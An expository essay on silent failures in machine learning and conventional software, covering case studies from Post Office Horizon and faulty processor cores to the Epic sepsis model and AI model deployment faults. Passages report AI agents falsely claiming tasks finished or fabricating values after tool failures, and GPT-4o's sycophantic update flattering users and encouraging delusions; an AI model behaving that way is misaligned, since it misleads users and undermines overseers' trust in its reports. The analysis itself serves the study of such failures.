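Hallucination usually means that a language model produces content that its input or the facts do not support. If a model invents a file name and the program that tries to open the file reports an error, the model has hallucinated but has not failed silently. The email filter can fail silently without hallucinating, because it writes no text. Wu argues that the system around the model may be at fault even when the model fabricates text. In all four fabrication incidents he documents, software had given the model polluted material, such as old error messages, and the model wrote a fluent continuation, as it was trained to do.

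A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, but even a perfectly calibrated model can fail silently. Suppose a model gives 1,000 predictions a confidence of 0.95 and 950 of them are correct, as calibration requires. If staff review only predictions below 0.9, they will see none of the 50 mistakes. Another model might give 0.99 to every correct prediction and 0.8 to every wrong one. That model is badly miscalibrated, because its predictions at 0.8 are never right, but staff following the same rule would see every mistake.

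Bungert and colleagues make the same point without giving numbers. Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) support it in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* with tests on a wide range of medical images. They conclude that a confidence score's calibration and its ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs do not reliably indicate how well it detects wrong predictions.

Distribution shift is a common cause of failure, but it doesn't always cause failure, and failures also happen without it. A filter trained on English mail may still catch malicious messages in Dutch because the links look the same. Bungert and colleagues found confident mistakes on lung scans with no shift, where a malignant nodule looked like a typical benign one. For chest X-rays, they report a measure that they interpret as a silent failure rate. With the simplest confidence score, it rose from 15.3% without a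 shift to 23.1% on images from a source outside the training data.

Deliberate deception is the hardest of the four to establish, because it depends on why a model produced a falsehood. An AI agent that misreported its work to mislead its user would be deceiving even if a monitor caught it immediately, but the failure would not then be silent. Most silent failures can be explained without deception, as with the toy filter, which has four adjustable numbers and cannot form intentions.

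Agents that report on their own work are a less clear-cut case. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses "false success" to mean an agent's claim to have finished a task when the state of the system contradicts it. The definition requires only this mismatch, so it covers mistakes as well as lies.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) offers some evidence that many false reports are not lies. Depending on the prompt, agents responded to between 10% and 25% of tool failures by stating a value they didn't have or making up an excuse for not giving one. The most important factor was whether the tool's reply indicated the failure, and agents that received a clear indication reported it honestly. This pattern fits a model filling a gap better than one planning to mislead, although behaviour alone cannot establish intent. It also shows how a missing signal inside a system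 can cause a silent failure for the user, because an agent can't pass on a warning it never received.

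## Whether conventional software faults announce themselves

Many engineers assume that ordinary software usually gives a warning when it fails, and that machine learning is the exception. *Robust AI*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning systems, says that traditional software often fails loudly, with a crashed server or an error message, while a machine learning system often fails silently. One of the chapter's examples is a car whose perception system mistakes a truck for the sky.

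The same chapter also covers the 1999 loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. By its account, the lander's software registered the vibration of the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The software was ordinary handwritten code, and it went on to the next step as if the lander had reached the ground. Arguments for giving machine learning its own protection often start from the claim that conventional software fails visibly while models fail silently, so both parts of that claim need testing.

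### How software comes to be loud

A conventional program reports a fault only if somebody has arranged for it to. The usual methods all compare some state of the computer with an expectation that a person wrote down earlier.

| Mechanism | What the computer examines | What it compares this with |
|---|---|---|
| Type check | The kind of value, such as text or a number | The kinds that the operation accepts |
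| Range check | A value, or a position in a list | Fixed limits, such as the length of the list |
| Assertion | Any condition the programmer chose | "True", for example that deposits minus withdrawals equal the change in a balance |
| Memory protection | The address that a program tries to use | The addresses that the operating system has assigned to it |
| Exit code | The number a program returns when it ends | Zero, the convention for success |
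| Checksum | A short code recomputed from the data received | The code that the sender computed |

When a check fails, a program can raise an exception, which makes it abandon the current step and jump to whatever code its author wrote for that kind of error. If the author wrote none, the program stops and prints a message.

Software does not report a fault that nobody has written a check for. C, the language in which much of the world's system software is written, does not normally check whether a position in a list exists. A C program that asks for item 11 of a 10-item list may get whatever number is in the next slot of memory and continue calculating with it. Memory protection often misses the mistake, because operating systems assign memory in blocks of several thousand bytes and the next slot usually belongs to the same program.

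A crash is a fault in almost any program, so a tester can easily check for one without knowing what the program is for. Earl Barr, Mark Harman and colleagues call this kind of check an implicit oracle in their 2015 survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. To catch a wrong number in a payslip, however, someone has to know the right number.

### A fever model

Suppose a hospital has a model that estimates the probability of a bacterial infection from a patient's temperature T in degrees Celsius. Training has produced the formula

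z = −3 + 1.5(T − 37)

where z is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of infection divided by the probability of no infection. The formula from the email filter, p = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns it into a probability. Here is what the model returns for one patient, whose true temperature is 38.0 °C.

| What happens | T | z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thermometer works | 38.0 | −1.5 | 18% |
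| Another system sends the temperature in Fahrenheit | 100.4 | 92.1 | Almost 100% |
| The thermometer reads 0.6 °C too high | 38.6 | −0.6 | 35% |

The probability from the Fahrenheit reading is only about 10^-40 below 1, so a computer's standard arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. No living patient has a temperature of 100.4 °C, but the model raises no error because the formula is defined for every number. A programmer could easily prevent this by rejecting temperatures outside 30 to 45 °C.

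No range check can catch the faulty thermometer, because many sick people have a temperature of 38.6 °C and a check that rejected the false reading would also reject theirs. If the hospital orders a blood test for everyone above 30%, this patient gets one needlessly. If a thermometer read 0.6 °C too low, someone who needed the test would not get it. To discover the error, staff would have to take the temperature again with another thermometer.

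So far, the model is no worse than conventional software, because a handwritten rule to test everyone above 38.4 °C would make the same mistakes with the same readings. The two differ when the thermometer is right. A tester can read the handwritten rule and see that the program should not order a test at 38.0 °C, and a doctor can read it and object if it is bad medicine. No document gives the correct probability for the model to output at 38.0 °C. One patient's diagnosis can't show that 18% was wrong, so the hospital would need confirmed diagnoses for many patients with about that temperature.

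The email filter has a similar gap, because nobody has a complete written definition of a malicious message. People train a model when they can't write out the rule. If they could write a check that reliably separated the filter's right answers from its wrong ones, they could use that check instead of the filter.

This problem predates machine learning. Elaine Weyuker described it in ordinary code in her 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*. She called a program non-testable if it has no test oracle, meaning a way to check whether its output is correct, or if using the oracle would be too difficult in practice. Some of these programs are written because people don't already know the answer. Her remedies included independently writing a second program and comparing the results, and trying simple inputs whose answers are known.

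Testers can also check how outputs relate to one another. For example, the fever model should never give a hotter patient a lower probability. The model meets that requirement at every temperature, including the Fahrenheit one, so the check is useful but proves little. Testers of a payroll program usually have more correct answers to check its outputs against.

### Payslips and Post Office accounts

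Programmers can also write code that hides faults the software has detected. Suppose a payroll program looks up each employee's tax code on a server, and a hurried programmer has written it to catch any exception at this point and use the standard tax code instead. When the server fails to reply, the lookup raises an exception and the program discards it, which programmers call swallowing an exception. Every employee still gets a normal-looking payslip, but some of the payslips are wrong.

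The best-known silent failures in conventional software are probably those of Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the UK's Post Office. Branches began using it in 1999. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the person running the branch liable. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015 in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts.

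One such bug appeared in 2015 in Dalmellington, Scotland, when a branch manager recorded an £8,000 cash transfer. The screen stayed open, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon entered the sum four times. Each entry was well formed, but her branch then seemed to be £24,000 short. An earlier bug made branches appear to have balanced their books when they might have had a loss or a gain. According to notes of a 2010 meeting between Post Office and Fujitsu staff, that bug generated an error code, which reached Fujitsu but was not visible to the branches, whose managers the bug could ruin.

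English law had come to rely on a version of the claim that software faults are easy to notice. Prosecutors once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended scrapping that requirement. It cited the legal scholar Colin Tapper's view that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or result from incorrect data entry. Parliament scrapped the requirement in 1999, and courts then presumed that a computer had worked unless there was evidence to the contrary. A branch manager with no access to Fujitsu's error codes had little hope of finding such evidence.

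### Processors that get sums wrong

Swallowed exceptions and accounting bugs are mistakes in code, so somebody could find them by reading it. Silent data corruption, in which hardware produces a wrong result and reports no error, can occur even when the code is correct.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook that began with missing files. Before decompressing a file, a program calculated its size and checked that the result was above zero. On one machine the calculation sometimes returned zero for a good file, so the program skipped it. The program did check a state against a written expectation, but that check caused the data loss.

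The machine's logs showed no errors, and engineers found it only after turning on logging for every step on every machine involved. They then reduced the job to a single thread and traced the fault to core 59, one of the processor's many calculating units. The core correctly calculated the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 52 as 142, but for the power of 53 it returned 0 every time instead of 156. The engineers extracted 430,000 lines of low-level instructions and cut them to 60 that still reproduced the error, which gave them a test for finding other machines with the same defect.

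*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner et al., 2021) reports similar problems at Google. A data pipeline began to give wrong answers after a change to a software library. The change was correct, but it made servers rely more on some rarely used instructions, which a few machines carried out wrongly. In another case, a core encrypted data incorrectly and made the matching mistake when decrypting it. A test that encrypted and decrypted a file on that core would have passed, although decrypting the file on any other machine produced gibberish.

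Hochschild and colleagues write that most system software implicitly assumes fail-stop hardware, which halts when it breaks. They found a few bad cores per several thousand machines. Dixit and colleagues found hundreds of bad processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. Both counts are imprecise, but they suggest that roughly one machine in a thousand is affected. The problem persists. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) cites reports from Meta, Google and Alibaba of silent errors in processors and AI chips that had passed extensive validation.

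### Corruption during training

Training a large language model uses thousands of chips for weeks, so rare faults have many chances to occur. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites published figures from Meta and Google. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, a count that excludes any corruption it did not notice. Google estimated one silent data corruption event every week or two while training Gemini.

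Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that a cloud platform had withdrawn because they produced such errors. They paired each with a healthy server and trained identical models on both. Healthy servers all gave exactly the same results in this set-up, so any difference came from the faulty hardware. On the worst of the withdrawn servers, about 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while three of the others made no errors in that experiment.

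In training from scratch, the loss, a measure of the model's error, was nearly identical on faulty and healthy servers, but the models' weights drifted apart. One server made no errors for 450 steps, and then its model also began to drift quickly. An engineer watching only the loss curve would not have noticed a problem in any of these cases.

However, drift does not always cause harm. When the researchers trained an existing model further on question-answering tasks, most of the faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's. For the three tasks with detailed figures, those models' answers differed from the healthy model's no more than did those of a model trained on the same examples in a different order. But one faulty server's model scored zero on a reading test where the healthy server's model scored 90.8%, because its loss had jumped near the end of training.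 Anyone who tested that model before release would have noticed, since even guessing would have scored higher.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, likewise find that corruption can resemble harmless numerical noise or make training diverge. Their method checks for suspicious weight updates and repeats the latest training step when it finds one, which limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion weights.

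Such a method may have difficulty detecting some harmful faults. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models and deliberately corrupted 100,000 values at a time in 1% of the training steps. Errors in the "queries" and "keys", the numbers that determine how strongly each word influences the others, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest deviations at the end of training. Errors in most other parts of the model caused a bigger jump in the loss that later faded. The faults were artificial and corrupted many values at once. Final losses in clean runs differed by less than 0.0005, so even a small deviation could stand out clearly.

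Xia and colleagues propose calculating the queries and keys twice and comparing the results, along with two measures for the rest of the model that take less computation. In tests this slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%. It works for intermittent faults, the only kind they consider, but Facebook's core 59 would have given the same wrong answer both times. Ma and colleagues suggest having a spare set of chips repeat part of the work, which would catch that kind of fault. They also tried checksums like those Prata and colleagues had used successfully on matrix multiplication, but could not get them to detect the errors reliably.

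Unlike the email filter's verdicts, a multiplication has one right answer that a second, healthy chip can supply, even if no human knows it in advance. All these repairs depend on that property.

### Silent bugs in Keras and TensorFlow

Machine learning systems also contain a great deal of ordinary code, and its faults can be silent too. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) studied TensorFlow, a widely used software library for building models, and Keras, the part of it that most users work with. The team collected 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras. Three reviewers separately looked for bugs that others had reproduced, that caused no crash, hang or error message, and that the developers had since fixed. They ended up with 77.

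| What went wrong | Share of the 77 bugs |
|---|---|
| Calculation | 29.9% |
| Setting of a parameter | 20.8% |
| Displayed message | 19.5% |
| Saving or reloading a model | 13.0% |
| Reported shape of the data | 7.8% |
| Speed or memory use | 5.2% |
| Structure of the model | 3.9% |

The 77 silent bugs cannot be used to calculate how common such bugs are, because many of the 1,168 reports did not describe real bugs, and nobody reports a bug they don't notice. The researchers graded each bug by its effect. Some affected only the display, such as one that made a progress bar flood the screen with equals signs, but 13 of the calculation bugs and six of the saving bugs received the highest grade because they changed a model's results.

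In one case, a user trained a model to 100% accuracy, saved it, loaded it again and got 50%. Tambon and colleagues attribute the drop to weights that changed on reloading. But the reported loss stayed at zero, which should be impossible for a model that gets half its answers wrong, so the weights may have been fine and the accuracy figure wrong. Either way, the software displayed two inconsistent figures together without a warning.

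Another bug affected the average loss when the data did not divide evenly into batches. With three examples and a batch size of two, the first batch might have an average loss of 10 and the second, with its single example, a loss of 9. Keras averaged the two and reported 9.5. The correct average is (2 × 10 + 9)/3, or about 9.67, because the first batch has twice as many examples. A tester can catch the fault without knowing the correct average by changing the batch size, which should not affect the result.

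Keras had unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual functions, but they missed all 77 bugs, which then reached users. Of 103 users who answered a survey, 72.8% considered silent bugs a bigger problem than bugs that crash or hang. The researchers invited more than 4,000 people and also posted the survey on Reddit, so people with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply.

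However, many faults in machine learning code are easy to notice. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam et al., 2023) examined a sample of reports from 40 open-source systems and identified 109 bugs that affected machine learning components and 119 that did not. Of the first group, 52.2% caused a crash and 39.4% caused incorrect behaviour. The study classified symptoms only for that group, so it cannot show whether the other bugs were easier to notice. It does show that a machine learning component often stops with an error when the fault is in its code, for example when data arrives in the wrong shape, whereas no similar check detects a fault in the weights.

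### What difference is left

The common claim that conventional software fails visibly is therefore wrong as a general rule. Conventional systems can fail silently for years, and the gray failures at Azure are further examples of silent failure. In this respect, AI systems differ from conventional ones only in degree, and the difference shows up when people try to write a check, find a fault or confirm a repair.

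For almost every conventional failure here, someone could have written an exact check. The cash that arrives at one branch should equal the cash that left the other, and two healthy processors should compute the same value for a power of 1.1. People often don't write such checks because they don't expect the fault or don't want to use the extra computing. With a learned component, they can check the inputs for impossible values and the outputs for the right format, but they usually can't write an exact check for its judgment.

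Faults in conventional systems also tend to have a location. Facebook's engineers traced missing files to one core and 60 instructions, though they had full access to the machines and such work can take months. Even in ordinary code, the location isn't always clear. Tambon and colleagues could find the code changes that had fixed the bug in only 29 of the 77 cases. Morovati and colleagues found that bugs affecting machine learning components took more separate changes to fix than other bugs. When a filter with billions of weights lets through a malicious message, there may be no faulty part to find, because each weight contributed a little and the same weights sort other messages correctly.

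The two differ most when an engineer tries to confirm a repair. To test a replacement for core 59, an engineer can calculate 1.1 to the power of 53 again and look for 156. A correct result shows that this error has gone, though the new processor may have other faults. The toy email filter is harder to repair. It gave a score of 0.27 to the malicious message that a thief sent from a known correspondent's account. Changing the weight for known senders from −3.0 to −1.9 raises the score to 0.52 and puts the message in quarantine. The change also quarantines every genuine message from a known correspondent that has the same kind of link and attachment.

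The company can only find out whether the new filter is better overall by running it on a large sample of mail that people have labelled. Even with 3,000 malicious messages in the sample, a measured catch rate of 98% has a margin of error of about half a percentage point, which is as large as the drop from 98% to 97.5% that let through five more messages a day.

Some models mostly avoid this problem because the right answer turns up later. A shop that forecasts next month's demand will know by the end of that month what its customers bought. Some conventional programs do have the problem. An engineer who uses only handwritten equations to simulate how an earthquake would shake an unbuilt bridge may never learn whether the answer was right.

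## Silent failures without an attacker

Models often fail without being attacked. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) separates failures caused by an adversary from unintentional ones, in which a system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". Its six types of unintentional failure include failing to adapt to an environment unlike the one in testing, and failing because nobody tested the system in realistic conditions. The definition covers a model that does exactly what it learned in training, but not a bug in the software that serves the model's answers. Such bugs can be just as hard to notice, and they caused some of the best-documented silent failures.

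### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and doctors want to treat it within hours. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software for US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. The model was a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as the toy email filter.

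*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. It found an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, repeats the study's findings that the model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis and that 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. By these rounded figures, in every 1,000 stays the model flagged about 23 of the 70 patients with sepsis, missed the other 47, and flagged about 170 patients without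 it.

Staff could see the false alarms, but the missed patients, like the email filter's missed messages, set off no alert. Doctors diagnosed many of those patients themselves and might have realised that the alarm had missed one, but a single miss proves little because nobody expects an alarm to be perfect. Someone had to decide which patients really had sepsis and count how many the model had missed to learn that it missed two out of three.

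Researchers at a hospital that used the model did so. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) dates the hospital stays they examined from December 2018 to October 2019. They published in June 2021, roughly three years after the model's release. The evidence was therefore in the hospital's records for about 20 months before other hospitals could read the result.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was about the test oracle, in this case the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A model that predicts billing codes well can still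 be of little use on a ward.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the gap also arose because the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. If the score then rises, the records show a correct prediction, but the doctor has learned nothing from it.

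### The same model with other patients

The Michigan result does not hold everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some of that spread probably comes from different ways of defining sepsis and counting predictions, but the patients differ too. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in one network. The researchers thought such models may be most useful where patients are less severely ill. This is distribution shift between places instead of over time, because the same formula is applied to different patients.

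Epic has since replaced the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* dates the second version to November 2022. This version uses a clinical definition of sepsis and is trained on each hospital's own records. Wong and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, where it did better than the first version on every measure. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. But as of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

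The four systems also needed very different settings.

| Health system | Score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases | AUC | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

Suppose Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37. Every patient with a score from 14 to 36 would have stopped triggering an alert, and the model would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The software would have reported no error. Staff would have noticed only that there were fewer alerts, and they might have been pleased. (Each system had adjusted the model to its own past patients, so the scores were never on quite the same scale.)

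Even a careful local check has a weakness, because the model can affect the labels. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having suspected infection if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, making the patient more likely to count as a correct prediction. A patient whom both the model and doctors missed would not count as a sepsis case. The researchers acknowledge both problems, though they found that sepsis rates at the four systems stayed close to historical levels after the new model arrived.

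The figures also exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the score then. These patients made up 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. A hospital that looks only at the AUC would not learn that such patients were excluded.

### What an average hides

A failure can also go unnoticed if it affects only a small group of the patients included in the calculation. Suppose a model is right on 95% of 10,000 cases, including 190 of the 200 cases of a rare type. If its accuracy on the rare type falls to 40%, it gets only 80 of those cases right. The total number of correct cases falls from 9,500 to 9,390, so overall accuracy falls only from 95% to 93.9%.

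The change in overall accuracy is the group's share of the cases multiplied by the change within the group, here 0.02 × 55 = 1.1 percentage points. Mistakes within the group have risen from 10 to 120. If the hospital had tested the model on only 1,000 cases, the margin of error on a 95% accuracy would be about 1.4 points, so the drop could be mistaken for random variation. With a larger sample, the hospital would be able to detect the drop in overall accuracy, but not identify the group responsible.

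An improvement elsewhere can hide the collapse completely. If the same update raises accuracy on the common cases from 95% to 96.2%, overall accuracy rises to about 95.1%, so the developer would report progress.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a real example in a model that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible.

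The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It had apparently learned to recognise the drain, which is easier to see than the collapsed lung and was present in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. But patients with a drain have already been treated, and an untreated pneumothorax can kill, so the model was worst at finding the patients who most needed treatment. This was a research model, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues do not report harm to any patient. They worry that a regulator could approve a similar model because of its overall AUC.

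They found a milder version in a model for hip fractures, which had an AUC of 0.994. The model caught 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which are breaks in the neck of the thigh bone. By those percentages, it missed about 12 fractures, about seven of them cervical, so an eighth of the patients accounted for more than half of the misses.

Such groups are hard to find because somebody has to think of them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three methods. Experts can list and label the important subgroups in advance, but they may leave one out. They can also look for a pattern in a model's mistakes, as the radiologist did, but they may miss a rare one. The third method is to use a clustering program to group images that the model represents similarly, then compare the groups' error rates. This worked fairly well on the chest X-rays, where drains were visible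 in 17% of the pneumothorax cases in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group. On a set of limb X-rays, it failed to separate the subgroups the researchers already knew about.

The problem is still open. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) is about hospitals that lack the records needed to define the groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that small differences in how a machine takes an image, which no clinical log records, can worsen a model's performance without setting off alarms designed to catch unfamiliar images. Clustering may not help either, because developers train models to ignore such differences, and the model's internal description of an image may therefore no longer contain them.

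### Two filters with the same test score

Two models can have the same test result but different weaknesses. The toy email filter gave a weight of 2.1 to a link to a new address and 1.4 to an attachment, for a total of 3.5. Suppose these links and attachments appeared only together in all the mail the company collected. Any two weights that add up to 3.5 would then fit the data equally well, so training could not determine how much each feature matters.

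Filter A puts all 3.5 on the link, and filter B puts all 3.5 on the attachment. Both give a stranger's message with a link and an attachment a score of 0.88. They agree on every message in the held-back test mail, because that mail came from the same collection as the training mail. Then criminals stop sending attachments and use only links. Filter A still gives their messages 0.88 and quarantines them, but filter B gives them 0.18 and delivers them.

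In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on data held back from training. They found that such models can behave very differently in use. In one experiment, they trained several models to read photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the training program's arbitrary choices. The models scored about the same on ordinary test images, but differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

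Filter B fails when mail shifts to link-only messages, but the shift alone does not explain the failure, since filter A handles the same mail. The main problem is that the company had no evidence for choosing between them. This problem is worse for a company that retrains its filter every month, because it could get filter A in May and filter B in June, see the same test score both times and conclude that nothing had changed. Testing with link-only messages would distinguish the two filters, but the company would have to suspect in advance that links and attachments might stop appearing together.

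### Three faults on Claude's servers

A model can also give worse answers when its weights have not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025 in the software that runs the company's Claude models.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take much longer inputs. This initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The routing was "sticky", meaning that someone who reached a wrong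 server once was likely to reach it again, so some users had problems for a whole conversation while others saw nothing unusual.

The second fault came from a wrong setting introduced on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. A reader would easily notice Thai in an English sentence, but the fault was silent for Anthropic until 2 September, when engineers identified it and reversed the change.

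The third bug was in a compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chips. When Claude writes, the server used a fast approximate method to find the most probable next tokens. With certain settings, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the bug until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug came and went depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were running.

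Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the routing fault began, and deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes a status notice that still described the affected share of Sonnet 4 requests as "a small percentage".

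Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers make spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. But it admits that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Averaging over all requests may also have hidden the problem. Suppose, purely for illustration, that requests sent to the wrong server failed 20 percentage points more often than others. When they made up 0.8% of traffic, the overall failure rate would have risen by 0.16 points, which a noisy evaluation would almost certainly miss. At 16% of traffic, it would have risen by 3.2 points.

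An evaluation that goes straight to a correctly configured server also cannot reveal that customers' requests are going somewhere else. Anthropic has promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use, and says this should catch errors like the routing fault. Privacy rules, though good policy, also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

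These were conventional faults, and the compiler bug had an exact test, because the same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one. But it never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution, so we don't know how many of that model's answers the bug spoiled.

### Complaints as a detector

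People also complain about models that have not changed, which complicates the criticism that Anthropic should have listened to its users sooner. *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports a study by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng of more than 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pairs of unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The researchers think people had become used to better models and raised their standards.

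A company that investigated every rise in complaints would therefore look for many faults that don't exist. Based on the study, it could instead compare complaints with a fixed reference, such as an older model the company knows it has not altered. If complaints about both models rise together, users' standards have probably changed, but if complaints about only one rise, something may have broken.

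### Goblins in the training data

Faults can also spread through training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. In November 2025, after complaints that a new model, GPT-5.1, was overfamiliar, OpenAI examined the model's verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%, although no evaluation score had dropped and no training measurement had jumped.

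OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.4, in which the habit was stronger, and by then it had already started training GPT-5.5. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward OpenAI used to train it tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. The habit also spread to answers without that personality. OpenAI attributes this partly to a feedback loop in which the model wrote about goblins, some of its answers became training examples, and later training made the habit stronger.

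A goblin in a metaphor does not make an answer wrong, so this was not strictly a silent failure. But a habit such as sounding too certain could spread the same way, and engineers could not find it by searching for one odd word.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Sometimes an update improves everything its makers measure and still makes the model behave worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version was sycophantic and that it flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported users' delusions.

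The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI had run several kinds of test.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which score answers to prepared questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality | Generally good |
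| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because its measures included thumbs up and thumbs down ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for earning a thumbs up. A model that learns to please people will do well on a test of whether they are pleased, even if its answers get worse in other ways. The offline evaluations didn't have this problem, but they weren't broad enough to detect flattery.

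Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published specification for model behaviour already had a whole section on avoiding sycophancy. But nobody had turned that rule into a measurement that could stop a release.

The experts' unease reached people who could have delayed the release, but OpenAI overruled it because the numbers looked good. It later called that decision "the wrong call". After the release, user feedback and the company's own monitoring made it clear by Sunday 27 April that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

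So the flattery took about three days to detect, compared with about three weeks for the first of Anthropic's faults. It was far easier to spot because it was a general trait of the new model, whereas the routing fault initially affected fewer than one request in a hundred. ChatGPT also had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many of them posted examples. During those three days, users who took the flattery for honest advice had no warning.

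### Claude Code in spring 2026

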